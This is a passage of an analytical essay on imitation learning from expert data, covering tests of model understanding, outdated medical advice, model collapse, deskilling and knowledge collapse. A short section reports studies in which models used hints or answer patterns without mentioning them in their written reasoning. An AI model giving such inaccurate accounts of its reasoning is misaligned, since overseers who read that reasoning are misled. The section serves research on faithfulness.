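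The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. The study also supports its claim about people with examples of mistakes they wouldn't make, without giving a human comparison group the same tasks. But the procedure is still useful for testing imitators, because definitions are easy to copy from text. Passing it would show that a model's explanation of a concept matches how it uses the concept, though not that the explanation guides the use. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests for similar gaps in models that produce predictions rather than explanations.

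### Whether models explain their own decisions accurately

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. The people who chose the right-hand stockings similarly gave reasons other than position.

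Models that write long reasoning before answering have the same problem to some degree. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. This matters for safety because people may read that reasoning to check what a model is doing.

Anthropic's researchers also compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add separately from learning to explain addition.

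Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think such divisions are normal in language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. The final verdict combines many contributions of uneven quality, and no juror understands the whole case. The part of a model that explains a task may therefore differ from the part that performs it. A wrong explanation is weak evidence that the decision was unsound, and a model that gives a poor answer may still contain a sound procedure that its other parts outweighed.

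Explanations have some value as evidence. When a model writes out its steps before it answers, researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the written reasoning plays some part in the decision. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task.

A model that imitates experts is at greater risk of giving reasons that didn't affect its answer if its training data includes the experts' explanations. For example, a model trained on radiologists' reports will learn to mention a destroyed rib when it diagnoses metastatic cancer, whether or not the rib affected its diagnosis.

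### Collins's Imitation Game

Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, developed a test with Robert Evans that uses an expert judge. The judge, who belongs to some group, sends written questions to a member of the group and to someone pretending to be one, then tries to tell which is which. In one version, color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision and often succeeded, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about color. People with normal vision were much worse at pretending to be color-blind. Collins also answered questions about gravitational waves well enough that most of the physicists who compared his answers with a colleague's could not tell which were his.

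Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a practice fluently with its practitioners without being able to carry it out. After years among gravitational wave researchers, he could talk about their subject, but he could not have built their detectors.

The game is much harder to pass on style alone than Gudibande's comparison, because an expert can press for detail, while a crowd worker sees only a confident answer. A language model that passed would show command of the language of a practice, but not that it could do the work, which the game never requires. The judges might recognize a model by its tone or speed, so the organizers would have to disguise both. Questions about recent disputes would be especially useful because, in Collins's view, a speaker has to keep up with a changing community.

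### Teaching people something new

A system that has surpassed the experts may be able to teach them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, without human games. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to a plan, and kept only those that helped to train another program and contained information missing from human games. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

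Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and then studied AlphaZero's moves. After studying them, they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

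This is good evidence that AlphaZero had knowledge people could use, although the study included only four grandmasters. Because the study measured their agreement with AlphaZero, it shows that they learned to choose the program's moves. It doesn't show how many more games they would win, or that they thought about the positions in the same way as the network.

AlphaZero did not learn by imitation, so its success is not evidence of what cloning preserves. A clone could still help novices even if it knew nothing that experts don't, much as GPT-4o's guidance did in the tutoring experiment.

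### The tests applied to a chest X-ray model

Imagine a model trained by behavioral cloning to write radiologists' reports from chest films. It agrees with them on 95 percent of new films from the same hospitals. The tests could examine it as follows:

| Test | Procedure | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Group films that the model scores alike, and check whether radiologists' readings still help to predict the result of a CT scan | Radiologists get little from the film that the model misses | What they learn from the patient's history |
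| One changed cue | Erase the chest tube from films of collapsed lungs | The diagnosis doesn't depend on the tube | Other shortcuts |
| Off-course start | Have it finish a half-written report that contains a mistake | It can correct an error instead of building on it | Whether it finds subtler errors |
| Planted anomalies | Mix in mirror-image films and unfamiliar implants, and let it decline | It notices these kinds of anomaly | Anomalies nobody thought of |
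| Explain, then apply | Ask for the signs of a collapsed lung, then have it point them out on new films | Its definition fits its readings | Whether those signs led to its diagnosis |
| Imitation Game | Have radiologists question it and a colleague about difficult cases | It can discuss the work as a radiologist would | Whether it can read a film |
| Teaching | Show radiologists cases where a CT scan proved it right and them wrong, then test them on new films | It has found something they can learn | Whether they learned the cue that it uses |

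The first and last tests use CT scans because radiologists' readings could contain the same mistakes as the model's. The teaching test also needs a comparison with a panel of radiologists, because a panel could teach the same lesson if the model's only advantage is averaging out radiologists' random errors.

### Experts fail some of these tests too

These standards may be too high, since skilled people would not meet them all. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that radiologists were searching for small growths. Most of the radiologists didn't report it, including many whose eyes had passed directly over it. People often give wrong reasons for their choices, and surgeons leave out much of what they do when they describe an operation, but nobody concludes from this that surgeons can't operate.

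The objection is right about explanations. An inaccurate account doesn't disprove a model's skill any more than an incomplete one disproves a surgeon's. The objection also shows that testers should give experts the same tasks under the same conditions, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not do.

Even if a model and a person had equal scores, their failures would not be equivalent. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many separate processes, but argue that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for one to be evidence of the others. A doctor who explains a disease well can probably also recognize it and predict its course. Testers have to check each of these abilities separately in a model.

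People's mistakes may also vary more than models' mistakes do. All eight models reported a collapsed lung on the same 148 films and were wrong on 42 of them, while each radiologist avoided some of those mistakes. Alur and colleagues selected these films because the models agreed, so the contrast is stronger there than it would be elsewhere. Still, the models had all learned from the same collection of films. A hospital can often catch one radiologist's mistake by asking another, but a second model with the same training may repeat the first one's mistake.

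## How imitation can hold practice to its past

A model that matches today's experts can become a poor guide if it stays the same while they revise their practice. Behavioral cloning doesn't help it keep up, because training penalizes any departure from the recorded behavior, whether it is an improvement or a mistake.

### Ten years of old records

Suppose doctors have treated a disease with drug A for ten years. A trial then shows that drug B saves more lives, and every doctor switches at once. If a model trained on the old cases gives drug B a probability of 0.01, its penalty is 4.6 for each new prescription and 0.01 for each old one. On held-out cases from the same ten years, this model would agree with the doctors every time, while a model that recommended drug B would never agree with them.

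The hospital retrains the model each year on all its cases, giving them equal weight and leaving out the date. After t years, the new practice makes up this share of the record:

t / (10 + t)

That share is 9 percent after one year and reaches half only after ten. If the software recommends whichever drug the model assigns the higher probability, it will keep recommending drug A for about a decade after doctors abandoned it. Choosing the most common move helped the chess models because weak players made many different mistakes, but here it suppresses the improvement because the better decision is rarer.

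The delay grows if some doctors follow the model. Suppose that a fixed share of them always prescribe what it recommends, while the rest prescribe drug B:

| Doctors who follow the model | Drug B's share after 1 year | Drug B's share after 10 years | Drug B reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 50% | After 10 years |
| A quarter | 6.8% | 37.5% | After 20 years |
| Half | 4.5% | 25% | Never |

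Real doctors who had heard about the trial would probably overrule the model more often over time, but they wouldn't all switch at once. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* notes that new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice, so a record of decisions can lag behind the evidence even without a model.

### Models and changed medical advice

Labels, like treatments, can go out of date. In 2016, experts published a new definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and new criteria for children followed in 2024. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews ten studies that used hospital records from 2010 to 2018, and warns that the sepsis studies used different definitions. None of the ten trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, so they can't show how quickly a model becomes outdated. This is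 hard to study with the database because each patient's dates are shifted at random to protect their privacy.

Some models still work fairly well after conditions change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined deaths in intensive care units in Silesia between 2010 and 2020. The associations of 15 of 37 factors with death differed between eras, even after adjustment for other factors. Yet a model fitted to earlier years ranked later patients well by risk. Its main error was predicting too many deaths, which developers can correct by lowering the baseline risk. However, this model predicted deaths, which doctors still want to know about, whereas a model of old prescriptions predicts choices that doctors no longer want to make.

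Language models learn medicine partly from text that reflects older advice. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, it found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it had concluded that they may help. Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 percent of the time.

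Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each question had three possible answers and guessing would have produced the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models did match the old answers better than the new ones, but mostly by small margins. Vladika and colleagues suggest this is because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, and found that older reviews were mentioned more often in the training data of one model, OLMo 2. But OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the new answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) also found that models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate on earlier versions of guidelines as on current ones.

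Newer models still sometimes give outdated advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) generated 630 cases from recent changes to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. On average, seven of Google's Gemini models followed the revised advice in 70.9 percent of cases. Like the Cochrane questions, these were written tests, so they don't show how often outdated advice reached patients.

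### The lock-in hypothesis

When doctors follow the hospital's model, the next version learns from their prescriptions as if they were independent evidence for drug A. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users could create a similar loop across a population and entrench false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. The people keep taking noisy measurements. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person treats as fresh evidence although it already includes their own opinion. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. The group is certain never to settle on the right answer if

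(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

A group of 100 people crosses this threshold when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Double counting then raises people's confidence faster than new measurements can correct them, so early errors never go away. A larger group doesn't necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another or suspect the double counting. In practice, doctors do compare notes, and a large trial can carry far more weight than one person's observations.

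Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing the people and another copy playing the adviser. On each of four political and social questions, the group converged near one extreme. But medical practice usually changes because of new evidence from outside, and the simulated people received none. Because they were all the same model, they may also have shared a tendency to drift the same way.

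The field data were less consistent. The researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, to see whether users' messages became less varied. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

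The researchers aren't certain why variety dropped, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. People can also ask about a narrower range of subjects without believing anything false. The conversations came from the general public, so they are weak evidence about whether the same loop affects expert practice.

### Keeping the model up to date

The hospital could shorten the ten-year delay by giving recent cases more weight. If each year's cases counted twice as much as those from the year before, drug B would make up just over half of the weighted record after one year. But all eleven years would then count only as much as two years of new cases, which could leave too little information about rare diseases. Adding the date as an input may work better, since the model could learn that doctors had switched drugs and still use old cases to learn what hadn't changed.

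Neither method helps if the new cases mostly repeat the model's advice. If half the doctors follow a model that recommends drug A, half of each year's new cases will still have drug A prescribed, so weighting those cases more heavily can't give drug B a majority. The hospital would also need to record which prescriptions followed the model's recommendation.

Retraining can directly target changes in medical guidance. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) does this using contrasts between the old and revised versions. It also warns that a model may defend outdated cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

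Regulation can delay retraining because a manufacturer may have to keep an approved medical model unchanged until a regulator reviews the new version. The US Food and Drug Administration can shorten this delay by approving a plan for specified updates in advance. Without an update, even a complete change in the hospital's records would not affect the model's advice.

Developers can avoid retraining by giving a language model the new guideline along with the case. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of answers that followed the revised advice by 15.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 points for a web search. Every model did worse with the outdated guideline than with none, so the method depends on finding the right version. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) switched a liver cancer model between two transplant standards just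 by changing its instructions, but presents this only as a proof of concept.

Even with the right guideline, models may apply only part of a change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0 percent of the changes, but its advice fully incorporated only 77.9 percent. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, recognized 90.8 percent and fully incorporated 58.5 percent. Telling it to prioritize the updated evidence raised the share it fully incorporated only to 59.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

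Only some of these failures come from repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers, and it often made other errors, such as leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 didn't fully incorporate the change, but they judged only 61 of those to be clinically incorrect.

These methods can help a model follow a revision that people have already made, but they don't give it a way to find the next one. Guidelines are themselves agreements among experts. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, argues that they set general professional standards without describing the best treatment for each patient. Doctors still have to resolve conflicts between guidelines, new evidence and their own experience.

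### Learning from the direction of change

A record with dates also shows the direction in which a practice has been changing, and a model might use this to anticipate what comes next. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on moral values in *ProgressGym*. They adapted 18 language models to texts from the 13th to the 21st centuries, two per century, to stand in for people of each period. An AI system then had to follow the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with a stand-in that was also learning from it.

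Some methods trained the system only on the current century's preferences, while others extended past trends and trained it on predicted preferences. In the prediction test, the best method that used only current preferences scored 31.7, and the best that extended trends scored 31.3. When the system and the stand-in influenced each other, extending trends scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical changes in values.

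The scoring also counts closeness to later values as progress. Extending a trend doesn't show whether the trend is an improvement, and doctors sometimes adopt a treatment widely before discovering it does harm. A method that extends trends would also have trouble predicting drug B, because a record containing only drug A shows no trend towards anything else.

### Open problems and checkable answers

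Outcome-based training can reward a decision that no expert has made, as long as someone can tell whether it worked. Recent results in mathematics show how far such systems can go beyond what humans have done. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

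OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems on a budget of $300 each, while four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

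Astra could not have copied its solutions, because nobody had published any before its training data ended. So a system that began by imitating human writing can go beyond what humans have written. But as with ARC-AGI-3, the results don't show that imitation alone was enough. During the test, Astra could keep revising a proof until Lean accepted it or the budget ran out. It also had access to 476,000 mathematics papers, so it was still building on human work.

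In mathematics, people can recognize a correct answer without knowing it beforehand. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* includes unanswered questions for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. A correct proof passes the check whether its approach is surprising or conventional.

To check drug B, doctors instead have to give it to patients, wait, and compare the results with those of similar patients who took drug A. Ten years of records on drug A alone can't supply that comparison, even if they show exactly who survived. An unsuccessful treatment can injure someone, whereas a failed proof wastes computing time. Patients may also disagree about what counts as success, for example if a drug prolongs life but has severe side effects.

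Developers may reward agreement with experts because they can measure it. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) evaluates its model largely by agreement with reference answers and the decision paths in guidelines, and warns that such a model can still give fluent but outdated advice. If the reward comes from an old guideline, training on it penalizes improvements on that guideline, just as cloning expert behavior does.

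Some medical questions are easier to check than others. A biopsy can settle whether a breast lesion is cancer, but finding out whether treating that cancer helped the patient may take years and requires a comparison with similar patients who were not treated.

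## Whether imitators need a continuing supply of expert data

A model that learns by imitation can follow a change in practice only after experts have made it and someone has recorded their decisions. Chest X-rays from before 2020, for example, contain no cases of COVID-19, however many a developer collects.

Any record also contains few examples of rare cases. If one film in 10,000 shows a certain disease, a collection of 158,323 films, the number Zech and colleagues used, would contain about 16 examples. Collecting for longer helps, but older films become less useful as scanners and treatments change. If a film stays useful for only five years, the number of useful examples stops growing after five years, and the hospital then needs new ones to keep that number from falling.

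Developers could try to fill such gaps with synthetic data, meaning examples that a model has generated. They may also collect it by accident, since much new text on the web now comes from language models.

### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. They call the result model collapse. In its early stage, models lose information about rare cases. In its late stage, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is chance:

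1. Developers train a model on real examples, which include only a few rare cases.
2. The model generates a new dataset of limited size. By chance, some rare cases may not appear in it.
3. The next model learns only from the new dataset. If a case is missing, the model has no way to learn that it exists.
4. Each further round gives the surviving rare cases another chance to disappear, but the lost ones cannot return.

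This happens even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly. Suppose each dataset contains 1,000 films. The chance that a finding has vanished is roughly:

| Original frequency | After 1 generated dataset | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If many hospitals ran this process, most would lose the rarest finding, but its average frequency across all of them would stay the same because it would become more common in the few that kept it. If the process continued for long enough, each hospital would be left with only one kind of film.

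The loss can also grow if a model is too simple to represent its data or if training fails to find the best version of the model.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model, with text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on the original text had a perplexity of 34. When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. In one example, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers generated text with a method that favors likely continuations, which probably sped up the loss of unlikely ones.

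### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the web doesn't replace the old text. They compared models trained only on the latest generated data with models trained on the original data plus everything generated since. For small language models that wrote children's stories, error grew when new data replaced the old but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so this experiment didn't test how well accumulation preserves human writing.

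They also proved a result for a simple linear model. Count the error from the first round of training as one unit. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds another unit, so the error after n rounds is n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in round i, and it adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

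After 100 rounds, the error is therefore 100 units with replacement but about 1.63 with accumulation.

A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulation greatly slowed the loss of quality, and the images still varied in major features such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. A rare disease could similarly disappear from a medical model with little effect on its overall score.

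Later work adds qualifications. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may affect languages with little written material earlier and more severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes to forecast, from a single generation, the risk that a model's coverage of rare cases will fall below a chosen level. That risk addresses the problem more directly than average error does.

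Keeping the original data preserves what a model could learn from it. But that data has no information about a disease that appeared after it was collected, so developers still need people who make new decisions without copying the model.

### Endoscopists working without AI

Experts who rely on AI may lose some of the skill that made their decisions worth recording. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

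The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

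The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

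Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, no better than the rate before the software arrived, which is another reason for caution. Something in the later period, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the software. A loss of skill could also have lowered both rates.

A literature search for the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

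| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had AI. But some of them performed few examinations after it was removed, and ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

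The trials also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once endoscopists stop using the software. Even temporary deskilling would affect training data, because a clinic that uses AI most days would record poorer decisions on the days without it.

### Fewer public questions and fewer beginners

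Programmers have long posted problems on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answer them. Companies have trained language models on these exchanges. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Experienced users posted less too, so the fall wasn't limited to beginners' questions. Programmers presumably still solve new problems, but if they do so in conversations with an AI system, only they and the company that runs the system have a record of the solutions.

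Future experts also need entry-level jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of these workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 percent of its original level instead of 110 percent). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

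The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young people, not from more of them leaving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace written knowledge, which is what formal education mostly teaches, while making experienced workers' tacit knowledge more useful. The pattern across occupations fits this idea, but they warn that their figures do not show that AI caused the decline. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap shrinks when they control for education.

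Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analyzed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, a large increase in an occupation's exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

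Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work and that it kept widening through mid-2026. They also find that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. Many jobs are exposed to both AI and remote work, so their effects are hard to separate.

The supply of experts depends less on why the hiring of beginners has declined than on whether the decline lasts. A profession that hires fewer beginners for any reason will probably have fewer experienced members in 20 years, unless people learn the work in another way.

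### Buying expert data

AI companies have responded to the shortage of suitable data partly by paying specialists to produce it. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had recruited more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. The same month, TechCrunch reported that Mercor, a company that finds specialists for such work, was valued at $10 billion and was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Specialists in this market write problems, demonstrate solutions and grade models' answers.

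Developers pay these prices because they expect new expert data to improve their models, but that doesn't mean the models could never improve without it. A banker who writes up an invented deal also leaves a different record from one negotiating a real deal, and may leave out some decisions, as surgeons do when they describe an operation. The market also depends on skills that people learned elsewhere, and paying former bankers for their time does not train new ones.

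### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Copying can undermine the learning it depends on. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) relates model collapse to a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. In a changing environment, learning for oneself gives current information but takes more effort than copying. Copiers do well when most people around them are learners. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated behavior, until they do no better than learners. The population is then no better off than if nobody had copied.

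*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, develops a related model for AI. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to understand stocks and bonds and know how much risk he can tolerate. People who study a question gain both kinds of knowledge and add a little to the general knowledge that everyone uses. If AI gives them accurate personal advice, they have less reason to study, so general knowledge stops growing or declines.

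Better advice could then lead to worse decisions. Suppose the quality of a decision is general knowledge multiplied by personal knowledge. With made-up values of 0.8 and 0.6, quality is 0.48. If AI raises personal knowledge to 0.9, quality rises to 0.72. But if people then study less and general knowledge falls to 0.5, quality drops to 0.45, below where it started.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, general knowledge can eventually vanish, but only if the advice is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their effort in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says that summaries often leave out these conditions. Better sharing of human knowledge makes collapse less likely in the model.

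Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes the model for treating people as identical groups that succeed one another without overlapping, which leaves no older generation to teach the young and nobody who enjoys learning more than others. The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also questionable. It is reasonable for a system that only repeats what people know, but OpenAI's published proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems are a clear exception.

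*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop like the one in the lock-in hypothesis, where an AI adviser returns people's own beliefs to them. In the model, a system that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve learning, while systems trained on local or specialized data can. This complicates the case for retraining frequently to keep up with experts.

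### Learning Go without human games

Outcome-based training can remove the need for expert records. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict strong human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

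DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. Past a certain point, matching experts' moves more often no longer indicated better play.

AlphaGo Zero still used a form of imitation. In each position, the program searched ahead and usually found a better move than its network had first suggested. The network then learned to predict the move the search favored and who would win. In effect, the search replaced the human expert, and it improved as the network did.

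The program learned from its own output without collapsing because each game gave it new information. The rules of Go determined who had won, regardless of what the network expected. Synthetic data can also be useful in other fields if something independent of the model checks it. A generated proof is sound if it passes a computer check, but a generated X-ray with a generated label may only repeat the model's mistakes.

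DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried a comparable approach with a language model in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the right format, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had first learned from human text, and people had written the problems. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave the next version some worked examples first. Training on checkable answers reduced the need for demonstrations in mathematics, but human data was still necessary.

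### Slow, rare and disputed outcomes

Colonoscopy gives much poorer feedback than Go. A laboratory test can show whether a growth was an adenoma, but only if the endoscopist found and removed it. A missed adenoma may take years to become cancer, and many never do. Software that learned from laboratory results alone would get better at judging the growths that endoscopists already notice, but would learn little about the ones they overlook. A second examination soon after the first can reveal some of the missed growths, but it requires another skilled endoscopist and a willing patient.

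Rare outcomes are another problem. Few fire crews experience a floor collapse, and nobody would send crews into burning houses so that a system could learn about collapses. A simulator could supply thousands of them, but its designers would have to know how heat and sound behave when the fire is in the basement. If they got that wrong, the system would learn to handle simulated fires that behave differently from real ones.

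In other fields, people disagree about what counts as success. A child whose tutor reassures them may be happier but score lower on tests than one whose tutor corrects every mistake. Developers can ask experts to write a scoring guide and reward a model for meeting it, but the experts' judgment still enters training through the guide. The guide can also become outdated, as labels can, so somebody has to keep revising it.

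Developers may still need fewer expert decisions than before if they choose the cases well. In DAgger, experts already label the situations an imitator encounters, and a hospital could likewise send its doctors the films on which its models disagree. That would miss cases where all the models make the same mistake, so the hospital would also need doctors to read a random sample without seeing the software's answer. Their readings would provide new data independent of the software and give the doctors regular practice at working without it.
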